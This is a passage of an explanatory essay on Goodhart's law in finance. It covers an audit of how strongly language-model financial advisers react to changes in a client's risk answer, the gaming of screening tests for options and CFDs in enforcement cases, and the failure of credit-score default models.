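| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

All figures are in percentage points of the recommended stock share. The overall averages are much lower than the averages for households that changed their answer, because more than half of the households gave the same answer both times. The recommended stock share moved by at least 20 points for 23% to 35% of all households, depending on the model.

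Bakshi and colleagues tested the result by rewording the prompt in three ways, one of which told the model to act in the client's best interest. No model's swing changed by more than 2.5 points. Setting the models to give their least random replies made no detectable difference. The 2008 financial crisis doesn't explain the swing either, because the ratings that people in Basel and Berlin gave six months apart moved the advice by 11 to 18 points.

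Bakshi and colleagues also described 100 households from a 2022 survey to the models eleven times each, once for each possible risk answer from 0 to 10. Changing the answer from 0 to 10 raised the average recommended stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

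Real investors' portfolios vary much less with their risk answers than the models' advice does. In the panel, households one level apart on the four-level question differed by about 10 percentage points in the share of their assets they held in stocks, after controlling for the other facts. The models' advice differed by 20 to 29 points per level. This difference doesn't show that the models are wrong, since many households rarely adjust their portfolios and some might benefit from following their own preferences more closely.

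### How much of the swing is excessive

If a client's attitude to risk really changes, the advice should usually change too. Bakshi and colleagues therefore estimated how much a change in the client's answer could justify changing the advice. Under their discount for measurement error, a one-level change in the answer should move the estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a level. They applied this discount to each model's own response to risk attitude and called the result a reliability benchmark.

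That requires knowing how a model would respond to an attitude it knew exactly. To approximate this, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that answers to the question were very reliable. Without that line, five of the models responded 96% to 100% as strongly as they did with it. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the seven came close to the one-third that the discount would allow.

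On this basis the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the benchmark. Most of that result follows directly from the inputs:

*observed swing / benchmark swing ≈ k / λ*

Here *k* is the model's ordinary response divided by its response when told the answer is very reliable, and *λ* is the discount weight of 0.33. If *k* is 1, the ratio *k*/*λ* is about 3. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 it is 0.77/0.33, or 2.3. The ratio therefore depends mainly on how reliable the answers are. If their reliability is 0.57 instead of 0.47, the models moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as the benchmark. At a reliability of 0.8, six models still exceeded the benchmark by 35% to 46%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was statistically compatible with it. Bakshi and colleagues know of no single-question retest with reliability that high.

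The benchmark shares the discount formula's assumptions, including that errors are random and unrelated to the other facts in the profile. It also assumes that advice changes linearly with the answer. The most doubtful assumption is that a model's advice reflects its full response to risk attitude when the model is told that the answer is very reliable. If the model still discounted the answer, the benchmark is too low and the excess is overstated. If the model treated the statement about reliability as an instruction to rely even more on the answer, the excess is understated. The benchmark also assumes that each model adjusts its advice for risk attitude in a reasonable way, so advice could meet the benchmark and still be unsuitable.

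### Younger clients

The swing was about twice as large for clients under 40 (20.4 points on average) as for those aged 60 and over (10.0). Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also responded more strongly when they did. One extra point on the scale from 0 to 10 raised the stock share by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 and by 5.2 for those aged 60 and over. Less wealthy households also had larger swings, but once Bakshi and colleagues allowed for age, income and education, they found no clear separate effect of wealth.

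The models seem to limit how much older clients hold in stocks. Among clients who gave the most risk-tolerant answer, they recommended an average of 85% in stocks for those under 40 and 55% for those over 60. This resembles basing the allocation on the lower of a client's willingness and capacity to take risk, with age in place of capacity. So the models use at least one fact that matters for capacity, mostly for clients who are willing to take a lot of risk.

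A larger response for younger clients may be justified. Under the rule that counts future earnings, if a worker's future pay is worth as much as their savings, raising the base share by 10 points raises the share of savings in stocks by 20 points, compared with 10 for a retiree with no future pay. But the strength of the models' response hardly differed between richer and poorer households, although the rule depends on savings as well as earnings. This looks more like a rule of thumb about age than a calculation of each household's resources. If a young client's answer changed only by mistake, a stronger response also makes the resulting error in their stock allocation larger.

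### Three ways to steady the advice

The simplest remedy that Bakshi and colleagues tested was a warning in the prompt that answers to the risk question were not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models and by 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell to 5.2 points, close to its benchmark of 4.6.

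The swing alone is not enough to judge whether the warning succeeded. The warning raised the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all financial risk, and cut it by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients with the two boldest answers. It also made the models rely more on age. In Mistral Large 4, the part of the advice that depended on age varied twice as much between clients as before.

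The swing is itself a proxy, and a firm could easily reduce it in ways that don't help clients. An adviser that put 40% of every client's money in stocks would have a swing of zero. Bakshi and colleagues therefore also divide the swing by the standard deviation of advice across clients, to show how large it is relative to the differences between clients. They warn that someone could tune an adviser to pass an audit on their panel without improving its advice, and suggest that firms test on their own returning clients.

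Bakshi and colleagues' second remedy was to include the client's answers to three more questions, which asked how likely the client would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund, 5% in a conservative stock and 10% in government bonds. They tried this with the Basel and Berlin participants. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but the differences in advice between people shrank about as much, so for six of the seven models the ratio didn't detectably improve. The average recommended stock share also fell by 6 to 12 points. The three questions concern particular products and don't all measure the same attitude, so this isn't a test of a proper questionnaire with many similar questions.

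Asking the client about the change worked far better. In this test, each of 200 households had a previous answer on file and a new answer one level away from it. The adviser asked which statement best described the client's current willingness to take risk, and whether any difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. The scripted client then corrected or confirmed the new answer. The table gives averages for the seven models, in percentage points.

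| How the model gave advice | Change in stock share after a mistaken answer | Change after a deliberate one |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| At once, with the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After asking the client | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning roughly halved the models' response to both mistakes and real changes, because it gave them no way to tell the two apart. The client's reply let them make that distinction. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well as a conversation, which suggests that the improvement came from the information.

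This was an easy test, though, because Bakshi and colleagues supplied the question and the scripted client stated the correct answer in full. The models only had to follow an explicit correction. The question allowed for an uncertain reply, but the researchers didn't script one.

A model that has to work out for itself what a client wants can get it wrong. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* tested language-model advisers that first elicited preferences from 64 people and then gave them advice. The models often matched human advisers at eliciting preferences, but as Ross and Lo point out, the advice could fail when the model had misunderstood what someone wanted. An adviser that asks clarifying questions should therefore show clients what it has recorded before it recommends anything.

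### Comparison with human advisers

*From Humans to Algorithms*, a 2026 working paper by Rumpf and colleagues, found that one language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as that of human advisers, both professional and lay. Bakshi and colleagues cite this finding but don't claim that language models advise worse than people.

In an earlier study, *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, the same team (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 424 independent German advisers and 450 lay people in 2015. Each person saw five investor profiles, each listing 14 characteristics, and chose how much of the investor's retirement money to put into risky assets. Both groups recommended more risk for investors with higher incomes, more wealth or less debt, and less for those who were older or more risk-averse. When asked which characteristics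 were relevant, 75% of the advisers ticked age, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance.

These advisers had no sales incentives in the experiment, and ticking a box doesn't prove that someone used the information. Advisers who took more risk in their own portfolios also tended to recommend more risk to others.

Rumpf and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Foerster and colleagues that used Canadian data on real client accounts and their advisers. The advisers responded to clients' risk tolerance and age, but differences between advisers explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all of the clients' characteristics combined.

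Human advice depends less on the stated risk answer, possibly because advisers give proper weight to the client's income and debts, or possibly because they recommend much the same portfolio to everyone. Only the first practice helps the client. Chance also affects the advice a household gets from a language model. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that advice depended more on which model a household consulted than on which country it lived in.

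King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models. All of them assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each. Most of the models were more cautious than the professionals and less responsive to differences in clients' circumstances. However, some newer models recommended more risk than the professionals, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations.

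The most cautious model's advice would turn £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, removing nearly all its advantage. The researchers assumed the AI advice was free.

Calling the models too cautious assumes that the professionals' recommendations were about right. The professionals worked in private banking in Western Europe and took the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, according to *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier draft that covered two language models. More than a third of their real clients had over $30 million, so the professionals' habits may not suit someone with modest savings. They also tended to apply their own investment preferences to their clients.

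The claim that caution brought little reduction in risk also depends on the time horizon. In the draft's figures, moving to the next safer portfolio lowers expected return by about one percentage point a year but changes volatility over ten years by only about 0.35 points. A client who might need the money next year has more reason to worry about losses over a single year. Higher expected wealth does not measure suitability, because a client who holds too much in stocks also earns more on average.

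Differences in the client descriptions may explain why the King's study seems to contradict the retest audit, in which the models responded very strongly to clients. Bakshi and colleagues' prompts included an explicit answer about risk, whereas advisers in the King's study had to judge the client's attitude from details such as age, wealth, investment experience and lifestyle. Models could easily react strongly to a plainly stated preference and weakly to circumstances that need interpretation, which would also fit Ross and Lo's results.

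### Heavy reliance without optimisation

None of these studies shows that developers trained the models to follow risk answers. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) note that general-purpose language models aren't optimised to improve household financial decisions. An audit of finished models can measure how much the advice depends on the risk answer, but not how that dependence arose.

One more ordinary explanation is that models learn from text that includes the common advice that cautious people should hold bonds and bold people should hold stocks. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that the models' recommendations resembled retail financial advice more than academic finance. Training a model to do what users ask could also teach it to defer to stated preferences in general. The form of the prompt may matter too. Bakshi and colleagues quoted the risk question and the client's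 answer in full, just before asking for a single number, but gave each of the client's other circumstances only one short line.

The evidence so far supports the claim that models rely too much on the stated risk answer, an imperfect proxy. Nobody has tested whether optimisation caused this, as Goodhart's law in the strict sense requires. To test it, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after a stage of training, or train two copies with different rewards. If the weight on the risk answer rose only when the reward depended on it, the reward would be the likely cause.

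Testing could favor advisers that respond strongly to the stated risk answer. Developers often check an adviser by giving it invented clients and confirming that bolder ones get more stocks. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this test rewards the same sensitivity that turns a client's error into a large change in advice. If a developer released whichever version responded most clearly to the risk answer, they would be selecting for that sensitivity, even if no one ever used the answer in training. Pairing each test client with a second answer from the same person would expose the problem, and it is cheap to do. The main audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees to the model providers.

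### Whether suitability rules cover chatbots

Ross and Lo argue that advice which reduces a client's whole situation to one input is unsuitable under the legal standard for financial advice. That standard applies to firms and professionals, not to software itself, so a bank or robo-adviser that uses a language model to advise its clients is still responsible for the advice.

General-purpose chatbots are in a different position because the companies behind them are usually technology firms without a licence to give investment advice. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act covers those in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It is unclear whether a company that sells subscriptions to a general-purpose chatbot meets that definition when a user asks about stocks. According to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, Lo's concern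 is accountability. A human professional who gives bad advice can face a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of a licence.

In the United Kingdom, a business generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give advice about a particular investment. Telling someone to buy a named fund may count as such advice, but telling them to put 60% of their savings into stocks is usually too general. Every recommendation in the retest audit was of the general kind, even though the share of savings put into stocks affects a client's risk far more than the choice between two similar funds. The FCA launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI could change retail financial services and how regulators may need to respond.

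The same model can fall under different rules depending on who offers it. If a bank's app and a general chatbot both tell a client to put a house deposit into stocks, the suitability rules may apply only to the bank.

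## When clients, sellers and firms steer the answers

Most of the errors considered so far are honest, such as misreading a question or answering in an unusually bold mood. But people also change their answers on purpose when the result determines something they care about. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The clearest examples come from screening tests for options and other risky products, which applicants usually want to pass.

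### What each party wants and can change

A client taking a screening test wants access to the product, controls the answers, and can often change them and reapply after a rejection. A seller on commission wants the sale and can suggest answers or alter the client's recorded profile. The firm wants revenue from trading and a file showing that it checked the client. A questionnaire with a passing score provides that file whether or not the answers are true. The firm also chooses the wording, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed.

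In the short run, nobody involved in the sale gains from a failing score. Later, the client may regret passing if they lose money, and the firm may regret it if a regulator investigates.

Unlimited attempts weaken a test even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a client's true score is 50, and random error has a standard deviation of 10. The client has a 16% chance of passing on any one attempt. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is:

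*1 − (1 − 0.16)ⁿ*

The chance of passing at least once is 29% with two attempts, 58% with five and more than 80% with ten. The firm then files the attempt that passed, which probably contains a large error in the client's favour.

A knowledge quiz is even easier to beat if the questions never change. Someone who guesses at ten questions with four options each has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting at least eight right. But if the quiz shows a score after each attempt, the same person can pass within 25 attempts by changing one answer at a time, without learning anything about the product. Binance Australia Derivatives, which sold cryptocurrency derivatives, required a mark of 80% on its quiz but allowed unlimited attempts at the same questions, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Oztures Trading Pty Ltd* (2026). The quiz was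 part of the agreed facts but was not itself a breach.

### Robinhood's approval software

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price until a set date. Options can produce larger and faster losses than shares, so American brokers must approve customers before letting them trade options.

In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution for failings that included how it approved customers for options trading, system outages and misleading information. Robinhood had relied on software it called "option account approval bots", with limited oversight by senior staff. FINRA found that the bots often accepted inconsistent or illogical information. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who did not meet its own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs. It neither admitted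 nor denied the findings.

Some of these customers were under 21 but claimed more than three years' experience of trading options, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robinhood to pay $70-million penalty after regulator says it misled millions* (2021). They would have had to start before they turned 18, a contradiction that comparing their age with their claimed experience would have exposed. FINRA also found that the bots approved certain customers with low risk tolerance, as quoted by Singer in *Securities Industry Commentator*.

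The Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* describes software that approved or denied applications almost instantly, without staff verifying what applicants reported. Rejected customers could resubmit the form with different answers and get approved. Robinhood began reviewing its options customers monthly in April 2020 and weekly in May 2021, and downgraded accounts that did not fit its criteria.

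Many customers had no need to exaggerate their experience, though. According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Robinhood Financial LLC Complaint*, about 68% of the Massachusetts customers whom Robinhood approved for options had reported no or limited investment experience. If so, part of the problem was Robinhood's low standard for approval, which catching false answers would not have fixed.

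### Experience that grew too quickly

A client can gain at most one year of experience per year, so a firm can check changes in reported experience more easily than changes in reported attitude.

FINRA fined the broker TD Ameritrade $600,000 over the automated system it used to approve customers for options trading from November 2019 to October 2022, as ThinkAdvisor's *TD Ameritrade Hit With $600K FINRA Fine Over Options Trading Approvals* (2024) reports. Customers were supposed to have at least three years' experience with options to trade at the most advanced level. According to the ABA Banking Journal, FINRA alleged that the firm approved 1,288 customers with less than a year's experience for that level. The firm also allegedly approved 496 customers who claimed more than six years' experience after declaring less than one on an earlier application. TD Ameritrade neither admitted nor denied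 the allegations.

A similar case covers November 2019 to December 2024. FINRA settled it without a hearing, through a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals* summarises the letter but does not name the firm. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $650k fine on Interactive Brokers* reports the same fine for the same failings at Interactive Brokers.

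According to FindKnowDo's summary, the firm approved applicants who passed an options exam or claimed enough years of experience, without adequate verification. It let customers change their profiles repeatedly and did not compare the new profiles with the old. Over several years it automatically approved hundreds of customers whose reported experience had risen by more than two years within twelve months. One customer reported several figures, ranging from one year to more than ten, and was still approved.

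The firm also failed to keep records of applicants it rejected, including their names and the dates. These applicants saw a pop-up or an error message, so they knew their answers had failed and could try again without the firm recognising the second attempt.

There is little evidence on how often clients do this. Enforcement cases cover only firms that a regulator chose to pursue, and a count of 496 suspicious approvals cannot give a rate without the number of applicants. Some of the approved applicants may have corrected an earlier mistake or read the question differently the second time.

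Honest errors can also look like steering. Some people who fail a test scored badly by chance, so those who failed would do better on average on a second attempt even if nobody lied.

A firm could distinguish steering from random error by comparing applicants just below the pass mark with those just above it when each group next updates its answers. Random error should move both groups' scores by about the same amount. A much larger rise in scores among those who failed would suggest steering, or perhaps studying if the test includes a quiz.

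### When the seller's side changes the profile

Someone at the firm can also change a client's recorded answers directly. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026) reports that J.P. Morgan Securities accepted a censure and a $3.25 million fine in April 2026 for failing to reasonably supervise a representative. FINRA found that the firm had not responded reasonably to thousands of alerts about the representative's customers and had not contacted them to check that they understood and approved of the investment strategy. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

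FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Unauthorized and Unsuitable Leveraged Trading* describes a case with the same fine and the same failings, though it does not name the firm. It adds that the firm changed customers' risk tolerance from moderate to aggressive without validating the change. The firm also paid more than $55 million to customers who complained.

If a firm changes a client's risk score after choosing the portfolio, risky trades will look consistent with their profile, and a supervisor who compares the two will find less to question. This can happen with questionnaires that shape advice as well as with screening tests, because a seller can gain from a riskier sale even when there is no pass mark. But a case about one representative's customers can't show how common the practice is.

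### ASIC's allegations against eToro

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of an asset such as a currency or a share. The client puts down only part of the asset's value, so a small price movement can wipe out the stake. Since October 2021, Australian law has required firms to define a target market for such products and take reasonable steps to keep sales within it.

In 2023 ASIC, Australia's financial markets regulator, sued the trading platform eToro. ASIC alleges that eToro's target market for CFDs was far too broad and that its screening test was very difficult to fail. It also alleges that clients could change their answers without limit and that eToro prompted them if they selected answers that could make them fail.

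ASIC's *Amended Statement of claim* (2024) gives details of three versions of the test. The table shows what ASIC alleges about each.

| Period | Who failed | Example of someone who could pass |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to January 2022 | Anyone who scored 4 or less out of 41 | A client who had traded one stock, which earned 5 points, but had no financial knowledge and failed the quiz |
| January 2022 to July 2023 | Anyone who gave the worst answer to every question in either of two parts, one on experience and knowledge, the other on goals, risk attitude and finances | A client saving for a home who chose the lowest risk level but had $200,000 in cash |
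| From July 2023 | Anyone who chose the lowest of five risk levels or was saving for a home | A client saving for retirement who chose the second-lowest risk level |

In the version of the test that began in January 2022, one adequate answer could allegedly outweigh every other answer in the same part, which is the opposite of the lower-of rule. Clients who failed only the part on experience could still trade CFDs with leverage after making five other trades and waiting 30 days.

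From about December 2022, the quiz showed clients five statements about CFDs, two of them correct, and asked which were correct. Clients failed only if they misjudged at least four, so someone who marked each statement at random had an 81% chance (26 in 32) of passing.

ASIC alleges that eToro's test excluded 8% of retail clients at first and 6% later, according to Blockworks' *Australian regulator sues eToro over crypto-related CFDs*. CryptoSlate's *Australia ASIC sues eToro alleging lax oversight of crypto derivatives* reports that over 9,800 of eToro's CFD clients had said they had no financial knowledge. If ASIC is right, the test let these clients through even though they had not exaggerated their knowledge.

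The trial was due to continue on 27 and 28 April 2026. As of July, ASIC's page on the case listed no judgment, so all these claims about eToro are best treated as allegations.

### What ASIC found at 48 firms

ASIC has since reviewed the whole Australian CFD industry, and its *Risky business* (2026) describes tests of the account-opening process at 48 firms. Most firms used one set of questions to check whether a client was in the target market and a multiple-choice quiz to check knowledge or experience.

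Some firms simply asked clients to confirm that they were in the target market. Others offered financial goals that suited CFD trading, then grouped several other goals into one catch-all answer. Some asked about two or three criteria in a single yes-or-no question. ASIC also found forms on which no answer disqualified an applicant, so clearly unsuitable applicants could continue and staff had to catch them later.

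Some forms prompted clients on how to answer or encouraged them to change their answers. ASIC's objection is a good summary of causal failure: "A client can change their answers, but it doesn't change their circumstances."

A firm can also widen its definition of a suitable client without changing the questions. The CFD firm FXCM included people with a medium appetite for risk in its target market until ASIC temporarily stopped it from issuing CFDs to retail clients in December 2025. When ASIC sued eToro, ASIC deputy chair Sarah Court warned firms not to "reverse engineer their target markets" to fit the clients they already had.

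After ASIC intervened, 44 firms improved their questionnaires and 39 changed their target markets. It is too early to know whether these changes reduced harm, because the review's loss figures cover the year to June 2024, before the review began. In that year, 68% of retail clients lost money and 29% made a profit. If fewer clients lose money in later years, the new questionnaires might be part of the reason, but market conditions and the mix of clients will also have changed.

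### Safeguards and what they miss

Many firms ASIC reviewed now limit attempts at the knowledge quiz, usually to two with a waiting period in between, and draw the questions from a larger pool. Some firms permanently block applicants who give a disqualifying answer, or verify that their circumstances have changed before letting them reapply. These limits stop people from finding the right answers by trial and error. They do little about someone who gets the answers from a friend or a salesperson before the first attempt, or who fails at one firm and applies to another.

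Comparing an application with earlier ones can catch sudden changes. In October 2022, TD Ameritrade introduced reports to track changes in customers' information. Fidelity, another broker that FINRA fined over options approvals, added more verification for customers who materially change their reported finances or experience. It also limited how often customers could apply and began automatically checking their stated experience against their age, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options*. But a client who gives the same plausible false answers on every application will pass all of these checks.

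Asking the client about a changed answer is less useful here than for advice. It worked very well in Bakshi and colleagues' tests of language-model advisers, but the scripted clients had no reason to mislead. An applicant who wants to trade options will probably confirm whichever answer leads to approval, so the firm needs evidence, such as past trading statements.

Disqualifying answers prevent a strength in one area from outweighing a serious weakness in another. However, a form that rejects people as soon as they give such an answer also shows them which answer to change. A firm can reveal less by giving the result only at the end, but honest applicants then get a less useful explanation. The cut-off also has to be set at the right level. The 2023 version of eToro's test had two disqualifying answers but allegedly accepted four of the five risk levels.

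A firm can check a client's age, income and savings against documents, but not their willingness to take risk. ASIC found that CFD firms often failed to use the data on income, savings and source of funds they had already collected for anti-money-laundering checks.

Documents help only if someone checks them properly. Binance Australia Derivatives meant to serve only wholesale and sophisticated investors, who have fewer legal protections than retail clients. Its staff reviewed supporting documents by hand and rejected more than 500 of about 1,100 applications. Even so, 524 of its 611 clients should have been classified as retail. One individual was accepted after claiming to be an exempt public authority. Another claimed to hold a financial services licence, and the firm apparently never checked the public register.

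Some of those 524 clients had not misreported anything. The firm classed 460 of them as sophisticated investors without giving them the written reasons that the law requires, and that omission alone made them retail clients. The firm also accepted 33 people as wealthy without valid accountants' certificates, and their trading losses averaged about US$92,000 each. In March 2026 the court ordered the firm to pay a A$10 million penalty. The firm had already paid about A$13.1 million in compensation.

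Monitoring losses has the advantage that clients can't improve the result by changing their answers. ASIC found that most CFD firms did little or no such monitoring, and 42 firms made improvements during the review. One firm already had a dashboard, updated every two hours, that compared clients' losses with the wealth they had reported when they joined.

False answers can also weaken loss alerts. Suppose a client with 20,000 in savings claims to have 100,000, and the firm sets an alert for losses of 20% of reported wealth. The alert will go off only when the client has lost all 20,000. Loss alerts would work better if firms based them on verified savings. They also have to work quickly, because 67% of the new retail clients who first traded CFDs between July and September 2023 had stopped by the following June.

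### Whether strict tests exclude capable clients

A strict screening test will turn away some people who understand the product and can afford to lose their stake. The 29% of Australian retail clients who made a profit are a poor estimate of how many such people there are, because some of them were just lucky, and some clients who lost money may have understood the risks and been able to afford the loss.

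eToro's defence relies partly on how little its clients lost. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v eToro Aus Capital Limited (No 2)* (2025), a procedural ruling, eToro cites an expert report that puts the median loss at US$31.01. The report also found that 64% of clients had not lost more than US$250 after a month of trading. ASIC objected that a firm must assess its target market before selling the product, and that the report left out the top 4.3% of clients by deposit size. The judge allowed the evidence but left its relevance and weight for the trial.

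ASIC's figures are much higher. It alleges that about 22,125 clients who opened accounts between October 2021 and June 2023 lost a total of A$36.4 million, an average of about A$1,640 each. ASIC's and eToro's figures could both be right, because a few large losses can raise the average without affecting the median. According to eToro's expert, 10% of customers contributed 78% of all deposits. The median loss may also be small just because most clients deposited little, so it doesn't show that they understood CFDs or that the product suited them.

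Stricter requirements can backfire if the firm doesn't verify the answers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a product that requires three years' experience, and only 100 have it. If 10% of the other 900 falsely claim to qualify, the firm approves 190 people, 90 of whom lied. Now suppose the firm requires five years, which only 40 applicants have. If 10% of the other 960 lie, it approves 136 people, 96 of whom lied. The stricter rule excludes most of the 60 people with three to five years' experience, but the number of approved applicants who lied rises by six.

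Firms can grant access in stages. Robinhood, for example, had one level for basic options contracts and another for more advanced strategies. A beginner could start with small, simple trades and build a record the firm can verify, although past trades don't show whether the client can afford a larger loss.

Regulators can also limit the product itself. Australia caps the leverage that CFD firms can offer retail clients, which protects people however they answer a questionnaire. But the cap gives clients who want more leverage a reason to seek wholesale status, which depends on another screening test. In the year to June 2024, 70% of wholesale CFD clients lost money. The average loss among them was about A$88,000, compared with A$3,400 among retail clients who lost money. Wholesale clients may be wealthier, so the larger losses don't prove that firms misclassified them. ASIC has begun a review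 of how CFD firms decide who counts as wholesale.

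## Credit scoring, where the outcome can be checked

Borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can compare how well a credit score predicted defaults before and after lenders or borrowers had a reason to optimise the score. Nobody has managed to do this for risk questionnaires.

### How a credit score predicts default

The best-known American credit score, from the company FICO, ranks people by how likely they are to have a negative credit event, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. As Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) explain in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, the score reflects a person's credit history, including how much they owe, but not their income or assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

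Lenders usually combine the score with other facts in a statistical model fitted to past loans. With a single input *x*, a common form is:

*probability of repayment = F(a + bx)*

Here *F* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, *a* sets the general level and *b* is the weight on *x*. The lender finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit past loans, uses them to predict how new borrowers will behave, and waits. After two years or so it can calculate:

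*prediction error = actual default rate − predicted default rate*

This check is incomplete, because lenders see repayments only from people they lent to. A lender that rejects everyone below 600 never learns how many of them would have repaid. The default rate at a given score can also change when lenders change which applicants they accept, even if applicants behave the same.

### When lenders stopped looking beyond the score

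A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, but selling the mortgage passes most of that risk to the buyer. In securitisation, a firm buys many loans, pools them and sells investors the right to the repayments. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied securitised mortgages in the American subprime market, which served people with weaker credit. About 35% of subprime loans were securitised on average in 1997–2000, and about 70% from 2001.

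Investors could see a borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's price), but not what a loan officer had learned in conversation, for example that the borrower's job looked insecure. Economists call such knowledge soft information. It takes time to collect, and a lender that expects to sell the loan gains little from it.

Rajan and colleagues first measured how much of the variation in interest rates the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained each year. The share rose from about 3% in 1997 to almost 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with similar scores also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores from 500 to 599 and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores.

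A default model based on credit scores stopped predicting accurately as lenders came to rely more on scores. It should have kept working if lenders had done so simply because scores had improved. Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000, using the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other loan terms, then used it to predict defaults within two years on loans issued from 2001 to 2006. It predicted too few defaults in every year. Among loans from 2004, 13.9% defaulted, which was 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The average error was 14.7 points for loans from 2005 and 25.5 points for loans from 2006.

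This can happen without anyone falsifying a score. Suppose 100 applicants all have a score of 600. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default, while 20 are likely to lose their jobs and have a 50% risk. A careful lender identifies the 20 and lends only to the other 80, so 5% of its loans at this score default. A lender that doesn't check lends to all 100, and 14 default, though a model fitted to the careful lender's loans would still predict 5%.

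The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores or high loan-to-value ratios, about whom a lender has most to learn from further questions, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to low-documentation loans from early in the 1997–2000 period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation became so common. The average error was close to zero.

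Falling house prices also caused defaults, and may have hit borrowers with low scores hardest. But the model had already predicted too few defaults for loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. Rajan and colleagues also refitted the model each year to all earlier loans and added each state's later change in house prices, which a lender could not have known in advance. About half of the error remained.

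Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main explanation. They studied millions of American mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016. Both standard models and machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate for loans issued in different years from the loans used to fit them. This was true even after 2008, when the private securitisation market had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think the main reason is that the facts on a loan application don't have a stable relation to what later happens to the borrower. For example, a small deposit is much less dangerous if house prices are about to rise than if they are about to fall.

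So a large error in a default model doesn't by itself show a Goodhart effect, in which someone optimised the score. Rajan and colleagues' case for one rests on where the errors were largest and how much error remained after they allowed for house prices. Kiefer and Mayock's results don't contradict that evidence, but they make it harder to say how much of the failure came from lenders' behaviour. Kiefer and Mayock also found that fitting a model to loans from both good and bad years generally made the standard type of model more stable, but did little for the machine-learning method they tried.

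### Ranking borrowers and predicting a default rate

Responding to a Bloomberg article about score inflation, FICO (2019) said that a score ranks borrowers at a given time and is not a fixed estimate of risk. As a group, borrowers who score 660 should default less often than those who score 620, but both groups' default rates can change with unemployment, house prices and lenders' standards. FICO therefore advises lenders to track how defaults relate to scores and adjust their cut-offs if necessary.

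The distinction is sound. Suppose the default rates in three score bands rise from 2%, 5% and 10% to 6%, 15% and 30%. The ranking is unchanged, but a lender that set its interest rates for the old default rates will lose money. If it recovers half of each defaulted loan and has no funding costs, it breaks even on the middle band by charging 2.6% interest when 5% of borrowers default. If 15% default, it needs to charge 8.8%, and at the old interest rate it loses about 5.3% of what it lends.

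FICO's evidence is about how well its scores rank borrowers. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the score distributions of people who later defaulted and people who didn't. The statistic was slightly higher in 2019 than ten years earlier. But it could also rise if defaults increased mainly among people with low scores, where Rajan and colleagues found the largest errors. A score can therefore rank borrowers better while a model that uses it becomes less accurate.

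However, the ranking failed at one point among some American mortgages, where borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below.

### The jump at 620

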